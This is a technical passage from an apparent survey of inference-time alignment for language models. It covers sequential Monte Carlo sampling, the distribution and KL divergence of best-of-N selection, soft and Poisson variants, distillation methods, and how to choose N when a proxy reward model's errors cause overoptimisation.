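Their algorithm, VGB, moves at random through the tree of partial outputs, sometimes adding a token and sometimes erasing one, with probabilities that depend on the base model and the value estimates. They choose these probabilities so that, after enough steps, the complete outputs follow the tilted distribution even if the intermediate estimates are imperfect, provided the scores of complete outputs are right. In their experiments on balanced brackets and on generating test cases for Python programs, VGB matched the target distribution better than simpler samplers but took more steps.

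### Sequential Monte Carlo

A sampler can also correct for poor value estimates by running many partial outputs side by side. The simplest version, soft best-of-N, draws N complete outputs from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Jiao and colleagues prove that its distribution converges to the tilt as N grows if the reward is bounded. However, a few outputs may carry nearly all the weight. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of equally weighted samples is N divided by 1 + χ². In the constructed example, 100 draws are equivalent to about 19 such samples at the best β, and only 2 at β = 0.01.

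Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) moves some of the selection to an earlier stage, before the sampler has spent its effort on finished but unpromising outputs. In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the sampler keeps K partial outputs and extends each by one token. It then weights each of them by the change in its estimated value $\hat V$:

$$w_t = \frac{\hat V(y_{\le t})}{\hat V(y_{<t})}$$

When the new tokens come from the base model, an output's weight is its new estimated value divided by its previous one. An output whose estimated value rises from 2 to 6 has a weight of 3, and one whose value stays the same has a weight of 1. The sampler then draws a new set of K outputs at random in proportion to the weights, so it tends to copy the first output and drop the second. It repeats this until the outputs are complete, and in the last step it replaces the estimated value with the actual factor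 $e^{r/\beta}$.

That last step corrects for the value network's errors. When the weights along a complete output are multiplied together, the value estimates cancel, leaving only $e^{r/\beta}$ times a constant. An inaccurate estimate therefore misdirects the search but doesn't change the distribution SMC converges to as K grows. Controlled decoding has no such correction, so errors in its value network change the distribution it samples from.

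The correction is incomplete when K is finite. A poor estimate can make the sampler drop every copy of a partial output that would have turned out well, and the sampler cannot then recover it. Repeated copying also leaves many of the final outputs with the same opening, so they vary less than K independent samples would. Zhao and colleagues find that drawing new tokens from the base model works but may require a large K. They improve efficiency by drawing each new token from the base probabilities multiplied by $\hat V$, which combines token-level guidance with SMC's correction. Lu shows that the weights in this version measure how much the value estimate changes when the sampler recomputes it one step ahead. If the estimates were exact, every weight would be 1 and no correction would be needed.

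Zhao and colleagues also use SMC to check how close a sampler has come to the tilt. The SMC weights give an estimate of $Z$ that is correct on average, which yields a lower bound on $\log Z$. With at least one exact sample from the tilt, they can also compute an upper bound. The KL divergences between the sampler and the tilt, summed over both directions, are at most the gap between these bounds, so a small gap is evidence that the sampler has neither added unwanted outputs nor dropped whole groups of good ones. Both bounds take the proxy reward as given, so the gap can be small even if the sampler reproduces every one of the reward model's mistakes.

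## Best-of-N selection: the distribution it produces and its distance from the base

In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N complete outputs from the base model, scores each one with the reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. N is the only setting, and the method needs no penalty weight or value network. It has no explicit limit on drift, but it limits drift implicitly because the returned output is always one of N ordinary samples from the base model.

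### The winner's percentile

Let $u$ be an output's percentile, meaning the share of base outputs that score lower. If ties never occur, the percentile of a random base output is uniform between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile is at most $t$ only if all N draws are at or below $t$, which happens with probability $t^N$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's percentile:

$$p_N(u) = N u^{N-1}$$

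The base density is 1 at every percentile, so $Nu^{N-1}$ is also the density ratio. With N = 10, an output at the top becomes 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, one at the 90th percentile 3.9 times as likely, and one at the median a fiftieth as likely. Outputs above the 77th percentile become more likely and the rest become less likely.

Since $u$ is at most 1, no density ratio exceeds N. The win rate against the base model also follows directly. An output at percentile $u$ beats a random base output with probability $u$, so the win rate is the winner's average percentile:

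$$\int_0^1 u\cdot N u^{N-1}\,du = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

The same result follows from counting. Comparing the best-of-N output with one fresh base output involves N + 1 draws, each equally likely to be the best. N of these are best-of-N candidates, so the best-of-N output wins with probability N/(N + 1).

For the KL divergence, the average of $\log u$ under this density is −1/N, so

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

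A similar integral gives a χ² divergence of (N − 1)²/(2N − 1).

| N | Win rate | KL | χ² | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 4.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 3.62 | 49 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 499 | 1,000 |

The choice of measure matters a great deal at large N. Best-of-1,000 is only 1.6 times as far from the base as best-of-100 by KL divergence, but ten times as far by χ² divergence or the largest ratio. The win rate is nearly the same for both values of N. It is measured by the proxy reward, so outputs can be poor even with a 99.9% win rate.

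The cap on the density ratio limits how often best-of-N returns rare outputs that the reward model overrates, a protection the exponential tilt lacks. Suppose again that the reward model wrongly gives its highest score to one in a million base outputs. Best-of-100 returns one of them about 0.01% of the time, however high the mistaken score, whereas the tilt at β = 0.05 in the earlier example returned them 99.8% of the time. However, the cap rises in proportion to N, and overoptimisation can occur when N is too large.

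### When the same output can appear twice

The KL formula assumes that every output is vanishingly rare. Many papers used it as though it were exact, until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. For discrete outputs with no ties in reward, the exact probability that best-of-N returns $y$ is

$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

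where $F(y)$ is the base probability of drawing an output that scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the base probability of drawing one that scores strictly lower.

In the three-output example, A, B and C have base probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and C has the highest reward. Best-of-4 returns A with probability $0.5^4$ = 0.06, B with probability $0.9^4-0.5^4$ = 0.59 and C with probability $1-0.9^4$ = 0.34. The KL divergence is 0.53, compared with 0.64 from the formula, and the win rate is 76% instead of 80% if a tie counts as half a win. The formula overstates the divergence because C fills the top tenth of the percentile scale. The continuous calculation makes best-of-4 more likely to select from the top of that tenth than from the bottom, but here every point in it is the same output.

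The formula's error can grow without limit. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-N returns the bad one only if all N draws are bad, which has probability $2^{-N}$. As N grows, this probability approaches zero and the KL divergence from the base model levels off at log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 3.62 at N = 100 and keeps rising with N. The win rate against the base model levels off at 0.75, because half of the base model's outputs are also good and those comparisons are ties, each counted as half a win.

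How much this matters depends on how likely repeats are. If no single output has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. With N = 100 and δ equal to one in a million, the error is at most 0.02. Long, open-ended answers easily meet this condition, but answers to questions such as "What is the capital of France?" do not, because the model gives nearly the same answer every time. On hand-picked prompts of this kind with Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, the formula already overstated the divergence noticeably at N of about 20.

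Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that uses ε, the base probability of the output that won. Let $m=(1-\varepsilon)^N$ be the probability that N draws would all miss this output, and let $K_N$ be the value that the usual formula gives. The estimate is then

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}} = m\,\bigl(K_N+(N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)\bigr) + (1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{\varepsilon}$$

When ε is tiny, $m$ is close to 1 and the estimate reduces to $K_N$. When N is so large that a miss is very unlikely, the estimate is close to log(1/ε), the KL divergence of a method that always returns this output. In the two-output example with N = 10, the estimate is 0.687, the exact value is 0.685 and the usual formula gives 1.403.

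The estimate takes little compute, since a language model provides the probability of any text it generates. It never exceeds the value given by the usual formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true KL divergence. This is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. A single estimate can be far off when the best output is rare, because that output may or may not appear among the N draws, so it is better to average several estimates.

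Earlier comparisons that plotted reward against KL divergence using the formula were therefore biased against best-of-N, because they placed it at least as far from the base as it really was.

### Nearly the best win rate for its KL divergence

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which distribution has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. Since the win rate is the average percentile, this is the KL-regularised problem from the previous section with the percentile $u$ in place of the reward. The solution is therefore an exponential tilt, with density

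$$p_c(u)=\frac{c\,e^{cu}}{e^c-1}$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the optimisation, as 1/β does for an ordinary reward.

Best-of-N comes very close to this optimum. At N = 2 its win rate is 66.7%, while the best possible at the same KL divergence is 67.6%. At N = 4 the figures are 80.0% and 80.4%, and by N = 10 the gap is less than 0.05 percentage points. Drawing samples until one reaches a fixed score, a rule that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, does worse. At the KL divergence of best-of-10, its win rate is 87.7%, compared with 90.9% for best-of-10.

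Best-of-N is close to the optimum because it is itself a tilt, under a slightly different reward. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, point out that

$$N u^{N-1} = N\,e^{(N-1)\log u}$$

so best-of-N is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective when the reward is $\log u$ and β is 1/(N − 1). Near the top of the scale, $\log u$ is almost the same as $u-1$, and subtracting a constant from a reward changes nothing. The two tilts therefore treat good outputs alike. They differ more at the bottom, where $\log u$ falls towards minus infinity. Best-of-10 returns an output from the lower half of the base distribution 0.1% of the time, while the win-rate optimum with the same KL divergence does so 0.4% of the time.

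Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this reward is more robust to reward hacking than the raw score, because it depends only on ranks and because it discourages bad outputs more than it encourages excellent ones. Using only ranks does limit the harm from inflated scores, since a wildly inflated score has no more effect than one that is barely the highest. But discouraging low-ranked outputs does not help against overrated ones, which rank at the top.

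The near-optimality also applies only to the win rate. If the size of the reward matters, best-of-N can fall well short of the best trade-off. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs whose base probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.42 and an average reward of 0.24. Tilting the base distribution by the actual reward, with the same KL divergence, gives an average reward of 0.32. Best-of-4 returns the middle output half the time because that output ranks above the most common one, although its reward is only slightly higher. In this example, best-of-N does not come close to the optimal trade-off until N is about 50.

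Gui and colleagues still see an advantage in controlling drift through N rather than an explicit penalty. A trainer who penalises KL divergence has to estimate it from samples, and the optimiser may exploit errors in the estimate. Best-of-N limits KL divergence by construction, so the trainer doesn't have to estimate it.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N picks one of its N draws with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the draw's score, so the choice depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. As β approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-N. As β grows, it approaches a uniformly random choice among the draws, which is the same as sampling from the base model.

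Its density ratio for an output $y$ is

$$\frac{\pi_{N,\beta}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\frac{1}{N}\left(e^{r(y)/\beta}+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}e^{r(Y_i)/\beta}\right)}\right]$$

where $Y_1,\dots,Y_{N-1}$ are the other draws. The exponential tilt has the same numerator, but its denominator is the constant $Z$, the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all base outputs. Soft best-of-N replaces $Z$ with an average over the N draws, including $y$ itself. With more draws this average settles down to $Z$, and the distribution approaches the tilt $\pi^*$.

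*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* bounds the remaining distance:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{N,\beta}) \le \log\left(1+\frac{\chi^2}{N}\right)$$

Here χ² is the tilt's χ² divergence from the base distribution, which the paper writes as the squared coefficient of variation of $e^{r/\beta}$. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N for large N, and the paper proves that no faster rate is possible in general. In the constructed example with uniform scores, the tilt at β = 0.095 has a χ² divergence of 4.3, so the bound is 0.36 for 10 draws and 0.04 for 100.

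Less evenly spread scores can make convergence far slower. If a developer knows only that the rewards lie between 0 and 1, the paper's guarantee is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{N,\beta}) \le \frac{1}{N}\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)$$

which at β = 0.095 and N = 100 is 93, too large to be of any use. To guarantee a KL divergence of at most 0.1 from the tilt, β must be at least 0.27 with 100 draws and 0.12 with 10,000.

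Soft best-of-N converges slowly to the exact tilt when a few rare outputs score much higher than the rest, and in those cases it may be better not to converge. The denominator in the density ratio is at least $e^{r(y)/\beta}/N$, so soft best-of-N, like best-of-N, can multiply an output's base probability by at most N. In the one-in-a-million example, it returns the overrated outputs at most 0.01% of the time with 100 draws, even at the β where the exact tilt returns almost nothing else. A small N therefore limits the harm from rare errors, while β controls how strongly the method favours high scores among the outputs it draws.

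Every method that selects among complete outputs has trouble with long ones. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* examines this in a simplified model where an output consists of independent parts and its reward is their average. An exact tilt of the whole output gives the same result as a suitable tilt of each part, but best-of-N on whole outputs is not equivalent to best-of-N on each part. Suppose an output has 100 parts, each good with probability one half. Drawing every part twice and keeping the better version makes 75% of the parts good on average, whereas a complete output with at least 75 good parts appears only about three times in ten million draws. The same effect is a reason to select real text block by block, although its parts are not independent and scoring unfinished text requires something like the prefix scorers of controlled decoding. Beirami and colleagues note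 that blockwise selection generally reaches a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence with an N ten times smaller.

### Best-of-Poisson

The strength of ordinary best-of-N changes only in whole steps of N, and the step from N = 1 to N = 2 already raises the average percentile from 0.50 to 0.67. Soft best-of-N allows finer control but has two settings. Khalaf and colleagues propose Best-of-Poisson, which has a single continuous setting, μ. For each request, the sampler draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1 so that there is always at least one candidate, and runs best-of-N with that many samples.

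To derive the distribution, treat one draw as compulsory and the others as extra. The winner's percentile is at most $u$ if the compulsory draw is at or below $u$, which has probability $u$, and so are all the extra draws. For a Poisson number of extra draws, the latter probability is $e^{-\mu(1-u)}$. Multiplying the two and differentiating gives

$$q_\mu(u) = (1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

with an average percentile of

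$$1-\frac{1}{\mu}+\frac{1-e^{-\mu}}{\mu^2}$$

The largest density ratio is 1 + μ, which is also the average number of draws. At μ = 1 the average percentile is 0.63, a value that no fixed N gives.

The exponential factor makes this density resemble a tilt of the percentile. Khalaf and colleagues compared the two numerically at equal average reward. With uniform scores, the KL divergence of Best-of-Poisson from the base exceeded the tilt's by at most 0.007. For example, the tilt at β = 0.095 has an average reward of 0.905 and a KL divergence of 1.35. Best-of-Poisson matches both figures at μ = 9.4, with about 10.4 draws on average.

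Plain best-of-N is nearly as good by this test. Its KL divergence is about 0.02 above that of the tilt with the same average percentile at N = 2, and 0.005 above at N = 10. So the main practical advantage of Best-of-Poisson is that developers can adjust it smoothly, especially at low strength. Both methods use only the ranking of the scores, and neither closely approximates a tilt of the raw reward when a few outputs score far above the others.

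### Training one model to imitate best-of-N

Best-of-N needs N generations for every answer. Distillation moves this extra computation to training, by training a model whose single samples follow the best-of-N distribution. The simplest way is to collect many winners and fine-tune the base model on them, as Meta did for Llama 2. With unlimited data, the distribution that makes the winners most likely is the best-of-N distribution. However, Gui and colleagues found that fine-tuning on winners uses data inefficiently, and in their experiments it improved only marginally on the base model.

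Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the losers. For each prompt it takes the best and the worst of N samples and trains the model towards the gap between their log density ratios that true best-of-N would have. The formula for the density ratio gives that gap. The log ratio is $\log N+(N-1)\log u$, and the average of $\log u$ is −1/N for the best of N draws and $-(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1N)$ for the worst. The average gap is therefore

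$$(N-1)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{N-1}\right)$$

which is 18.2 for N = 8. Because the target is a known number, the developer has no penalty weight to tune.

Used alone, this objective constrains only the gap between the two answers, so the model can satisfy it by making both less likely, as long as the worse one loses more. In practice, much of the lost probability went to very long responses. BoNBoN prevents this by adding the simpler objective of making the winning answers likely. The best-of-N distribution is optimal for both objectives, so they do not conflict.

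Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN on dialogue and summarisation with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model. An existing reward model both ranked the samples and judged the results. For a given change in response length, BoNBoN had a higher win rate than DPO and IPO, two common methods that train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Where those methods reached a similar win rate, they nearly doubled the average response length. The estimated KL divergence often did not reflect these changes in length, so it may be a poor measure of what users would notice. Because the same model ranked the samples and judged the results, the experiment shows how well BoNBoN imitates best-of-N, but not whether the imitation holds up when the reward model is wrong.

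BOND, by Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, minimises a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the trained model and best-of-N. Minimising one amounts to fine-tuning on winners, which encourages the model to cover everything best-of-N produces. Minimising the other amounts to reinforcement learning with the log percentile as the reward, which encourages the model to avoid outputs that best-of-N rarely returns. To estimate an answer's percentile, BOND samples other answers to the same prompt, 16 in the first experiments, and counts how many score no higher. On a news summarisation task with a T5 model, training on the combination reduced both divergences, while training on either one alone did not.

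With a large N, this training takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to errors in the estimated percentiles. BOND avoids the problem by distilling best-of-2 into the model, using the result as the new starting point and distilling best-of-2 again. This works because taking the best of two winners, each the best of two draws, is the same as taking the best of four draws. If every round were exact, ten rounds would give best-of-1,024. In the summarisation experiments, reward levelled off when N was fixed at 4, 8 or 16, but kept rising in the iterative version. The fixed and iterative versions reached about the same reward at a given KL divergence.

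The practical version, J-BOND, needs only three samples per prompt, one from the model in training and two from a copy whose weights are a slowly moving average of the model's past weights. The model's answer receives a penalty of log 16 if it scores below both of the others, and none otherwise. A median answer loses to both a quarter of the time, so its average penalty is a quarter of log 16, or log 2, the same as the log percentile would give. On Gemma 7B, J-BOND achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of four penalty weights between 0.001 and 1. Both methods were optimising the reward used in that comparison, which is a proxy, so it matters that Sessa and colleagues also report better results in side-by-side comparisons and on standard benchmarks.

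Distillation loses the guarantee that makes best-of-N attractive, because a network that only approximates the best-of-N distribution can make some outputs more than N times as likely as they are under the base model. The very long responses in Gui and colleagues' experiments suggest that this happens. Iterative distillation also has no fixed N. Each exact round of best-of-2 doubles the largest possible density ratio, so the developer has to decide when to stop, much like choosing N in best-of-N.

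Developers can also keep best-of-N at generation time and train the base model to work well with it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) contrasts this inference-aware fine-tuning with distillation, where one round can at most match best-of-N on the original model. Inference-aware training applies the objective to the answer that best-of-N returns instead of to a single sample. Picking the highest score is not differentiable, but the density of the best-of-N distribution is, so gradient-based training is still possible. The trained model can benefit from producing varied attempts, since only the best one counts.

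## When more samples make best-of-N worse, and how to choose N

In best-of-N selection, a larger N makes it more likely that the candidates include a very good one. But each extra candidate also adds a chance that the reward model will score a bad output too highly, and keeping N small is the method's only safeguard against this. Huang and colleagues trace the method's theoretical weakness to N controlling both effects.

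Both effects appear in the constructed example, where outputs above the 99th percentile of proxy reward are worthless. The density of the winner's percentile is $Nu^{N-1}$, so the average true reward is

$$\int_0^{0.99} u\cdot N u^{N-1}\,du = \frac{N}{N+1}\cdot 0.99^{\,N+1}$$

The factor N/(N + 1) is the winners' average proxy reward, which rises towards 1 as N grows. The other factor falls because more of the winners come from the worthless top 1%.

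| N | Average proxy reward | Average true reward | Share of worthless outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.761 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.814 | 9.6% |
| 30 | 0.968 | 0.709 | 26.0% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.359 | 63.4% |

True reward peaks at 0.814, where N = 9 and N = 10 tie exactly. From N = 69 onwards, best-of-N is worse than a single draw from the base model.

If a share δ of base outputs is worthless but the reward model scores them above all others, going from N to N + 1 candidates raises true reward only while (N + 1)²δ is below 1. True reward therefore peaks at an N of about $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. If the reward model makes a hundred times fewer such errors, the best N is only about ten times larger.

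### When true reward has a single peak

Khalaf and colleagues ask whether this rise and fall is typical. Their theorem covers methods that have a single strength setting, such as N, and meet two conditions. One is that raising the setting always favours higher-scoring outputs over lower-scoring ones. Best-of-N meets this condition because going from $N_1$ to $N_2$ candidates multiplies an output's density by $(N_2/N_1)\,u^{N_2-N_1}$, which increases with the output's score percentile $u$.

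The other condition is that the rate at which the log density changes with the setting also increases with $u$. For best-of-N this rate is 1/N + log u, which is positive only above the percentile $e^{-1/N}$. At N = 10, a small increase in N makes outputs above about the 90th percentile more likely and all others less likely. Best-of-Poisson meets both conditions too.

The theorem shows that average true reward changes direction at most once as the setting increases. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), fall and then rise (which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking), or fall throughout.

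They state the theorem for every bounded true reward, but it does not hold for all of them. Suppose the true reward is 1 for outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles of proxy reward and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The average true reward of best-of-N is then 0.40 at N = 1, 0.61 at N = 3, 0.05 at N = 50 and 0.63 at N = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

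For best-of-N, a correct condition is easy to derive. Let $r(u)$ be the average true reward of outputs at percentile $u$, and let $T(N)$ be the average true reward of best-of-N. If $r$ is smooth, integrating by parts and then differentiating with respect to N gives

$$\frac{dT}{dN} = \int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^N\log\frac{1}{u}\,du$$

The weight $u^N\log(1/u)$ is positive and shifts towards higher percentiles as N grows. If $r$ rises up to some percentile and then falls, the integral may start positive, but once it turns negative it stays negative. So $T$ has at most one turning point if $r$ has at most one. A reward model could break this condition by overrating padded answers while scoring a few excellent ones even higher.

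### Choosing N with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, looks for the N at which true reward stops changing. It needs a sample of base outputs with both a proxy reward and a true reward for each. It replaces every proxy reward by its percentile in the sample and solves

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\log u)\,u^{N-1}\,du = 0$$

for N, using a sum over the sampled outputs in place of the integral. It then rounds the answer to a whole number. In the constructed example the solution is 9.49, which rounds to 9, one of the two best values.

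The same approach can set μ for Best-of-Poisson, or β for soft best-of-N when N is fixed. But the single-peak theorem does not cover soft best-of-N, and Khalaf and colleagues report numerical instability when they tune it this way.

A solution to this equation could also be a minimum, or one of several turning points, so it is safer to estimate the whole curve from the same labels. Sort the $m$ labelled outputs from lowest to highest proxy reward, and let $r_i$ be the true reward of the $i$-th. Then

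$$T(N)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\left(\frac{i}{m}\right)^{N}-\left(\frac{i-1}{m}\right)^{N}\right] r_i$$

The method's main limitation is that it needs true-reward labels. Khalaf and colleagues describe the labelling as a one-time calibration, and a developer could use a language model as a judge or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. A large N requires many labels because only the highest-scoring outputs then matter. If the effective sample size is approximated by dividing the number of labels by 1 + χ², 1,000 labelled outputs are equivalent to only about 20 for estimating true reward at N = 100. They would probably contain no examples of an error that affects one output in 10,000.

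Khalaf and colleagues tested their methods in two experiments with Pythia models. In the synthetic one, a small Pythia model wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and a reward model's scores served as the true reward. The proxy reward was identical except that it reversed the order of the best summaries, a group that ranged from the top 5% to the top 20%. As N increased, proxy reward rose while true reward rose and then fell, and HedgeTune located the peaks in true reward. When only the top 5% were reversed, soft best-of-N with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N once N reached about 50.

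These errors are artificial and fairly mild. Reversing the order gives the highest proxy reward to the summary at the threshold, which is still better than 95% of all summaries in the mildest setting and 80% in the harshest.

In the other experiment, the reward errors arose from training. The base model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, served as the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller proxy models, with 44 million parameters, on between 10,000 and 80,000 pairs of answers labelled by AlpacaRM. In half of the settings, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among people. They repeated each setting with four random seeds and used each proxy to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

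Where overoptimisation occurred, true reward peaked at a particular value of N in best-of-N and of μ in Best-of-Poisson, then declined. Soft best-of-N with a tuned β reached the peak true reward without the later decline. With some proxies, any selection reduced true reward, so sampling from the base model was best.

Both experiments had a true reward for every response, and the second had about ten million responses. They show that a developer with plentiful labels can find the peak, but not how well HedgeTune works with only a few hundred labels. Khalaf and colleagues say that when only preference data is available, an ordinary search over settings can still find a good one. Any N chosen in these ways reflects average performance across prompts, and Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where overoptimisation begins for a particular prompt.

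### Regret in expected reward

Tuning N finds the best version of best-of-N, but another selection rule might make better use of the same reward model. Huang and colleagues study this using regret, the amount by which a method's average true reward falls short of a comparator's. The comparator is any better distribution the developer would like to match. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on base outputs, and C the comparator's average density ratio, 1 + χ². A small C means the base distribution covers the comparator well.

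For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that once N is large enough compared with C,

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{C\,\log(1/\varepsilon^2)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

where ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The first term reflects the risk that the candidates include nothing as good as the comparator's outputs, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term is the cost of reward errors. It follows from the χ² bound, because for best-of-N the quantity 1 + χ² equals N²/(2N − 1), which is never more than N.

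Balancing the two terms gives an N proportional to $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ and a regret proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a regret below $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, which is proportional to ε. If the reward model's typical error falls tenfold, this lower limit also falls tenfold, but the regret bound for best-of-N falls only 4.6-fold.

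A better proof could not close the gap, because for every N, best-of-N does this badly in some cases. A large N fails when moderate errors affect rare outputs. Suppose 99% of base outputs have a true reward of 0.5 and are scored correctly, while the other 1% have a true reward of 0.4 but score just above 0.5. The root mean squared error is only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns an overrated output 63% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.437, compared with 0.499 for the base model. A small N would avoid most of this loss, but it fails when good outputs are rare, because a few draws will probably miss them.

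The hard case is different for each N, so C and ε alone are not enough to choose a safe N. A developer who can measure true reward on the task, as HedgeTune requires, may still be able to choose a better one. Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, achieves the faster rate by controlling the restraint separately from the number of samples.

Best-of-N achieves the faster rate, up to a logarithmic factor, when the comparator's *largest* density ratio, and not just the average, is small. If the largest ratio is $C_\infty$, the first term of the bound becomes $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, so a modest multiple of $C_\infty$ candidates is enough. Huang and colleagues expect the largest ratio to be far above the average in most cases. For an exponential tilt, the largest ratio can be exponentially large while the average stays close to constant.

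### Why win rate gives a different answer

Sriraman and Block argue that this apparent weakness comes from the choice of measures. They define regret as the shortfall in win rate against the base model. Their error measure, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, is the share of pairs of base outputs that the reward model misorders. A pair counts as half if it is tied under the reward model but not the true reward, or the reverse.

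They also measure coverage differently, using $\mathcal{E}_M$, the average amount by which the comparator's density ratio exceeds M under the base distribution. This equals the probability that capping every ratio at M removes from the comparator. In the three-output example with M = 2, only output C exceeds the cap, with a ratio of 4 and a base probability of 0.1, so $\mathcal{E}_2$ is 0.1 × (4 − 2) = 0.2.

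Their bound for best-of-N is

$$\text{regret} \lesssim N\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}}+\mathcal{E}_M, \qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}$$

The first term comes from the ratio bound, with N as the largest density ratio. They also prove that for any method that draws and scores base outputs, there are cases where the regret is at least a constant times the minimum of $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_M$ over M. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes within a logarithmic factor of this lower bound, so no other method of this kind can have much lower worst-case regret.

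Part of the disagreement comes from how much a rare, excellent output is worth. Suppose one base output in 1,000 has a true reward of 1 and the rest have rewards below 0.01. A method that always returns the best of the rest has an average reward at least 0.99 lower than one that returns the excellent output. But it beats 99.9% of base outputs, so its win rate is almost the same. Sriraman and Block point out that the hard cases of Huang and colleagues depend on outputs like these, which hardly affect the win rate.

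A low squared error limits how wrong the reward model can be about even a rare output, so a method can safely make a few rare outputs much more likely as long as the χ² divergence stays small. InferenceTimePessimism uses this property. Pairwise error doesn't measure the size of a mistake, so the reward model could be completely wrong about a small group of outputs and still have a low error. No method can then safely raise the probability of such a group very far, and capping the density ratio at N works about as well as anything more elaborate.

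Win rate sometimes makes best-of-N look worse than average reward does. In the example with 1% of outputs overrated by 0.1, best-of-100 loses only 0.06 in average reward compared with the base model, but its true win rate falls to 19%. Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N overoptimises when N is too large, and they propose a variant, top-quantile selection, whose guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples grows.

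The two analyses agree when answers are either right or wrong. A method's win rate is then one half plus half its gain in accuracy over the base model, so maximising one maximises the other. A comparator that returns only correct answers, in their original proportions, raises the probability of each by the same factor. Its largest density ratio therefore equals its average, and best-of-N achieves the faster rate under Huang and colleagues' measures too.

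Experiments suggest that the theoretical gap matters less than the choice of N. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on the GSM8K word problems with the OASST reward model, and accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. But Sriraman and Block note that across Huang and colleagues' tests, best-of-N with the best choice of N mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism, either scoring higher or needing fewer samples. The win-rate analysis seems more relevant for everyday chatbot answers, which people usually judge by comparison. The analysis of expected reward matters more when an exceptional output is worth far more than a good one.

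### When softening the selection helps

Soft best-of-N gives the developer a way to restrain selection without reducing N. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, its KL divergence from the base distribution is at most

$$\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

This is at most 1/β for any N, whereas the KL divergence of plain best-of-N can keep growing with N. In the constructed example, as N grows, the true reward of soft best-of-N at β = 0.095 approaches the exponential tilt's 0.806, while that of plain best-of-N approaches zero. Softening therefore makes a large N much safer, although plain best-of-10 has a slightly higher true reward, 0.814.

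To find out when softening helps in general, Aminian and colleagues compare upper bounds on regret, using percentiles as rewards. Let Δ be the size of the reward error on an output, and let $\hat p$ and $p^*$ be the base probabilities of drawing an output with the highest proxy reward and one with the highest true reward. With unlimited samples, their bounds are

$$\text{plain:}\quad \max\Delta\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat p}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p^*}}\right)$$

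$$\text{soft:}\quad \sqrt{\beta\log \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\!\left[e^{\Delta^2/\beta}\right]}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat p}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{p^*}}\right)+\beta\log\frac{1}{p^*}$$

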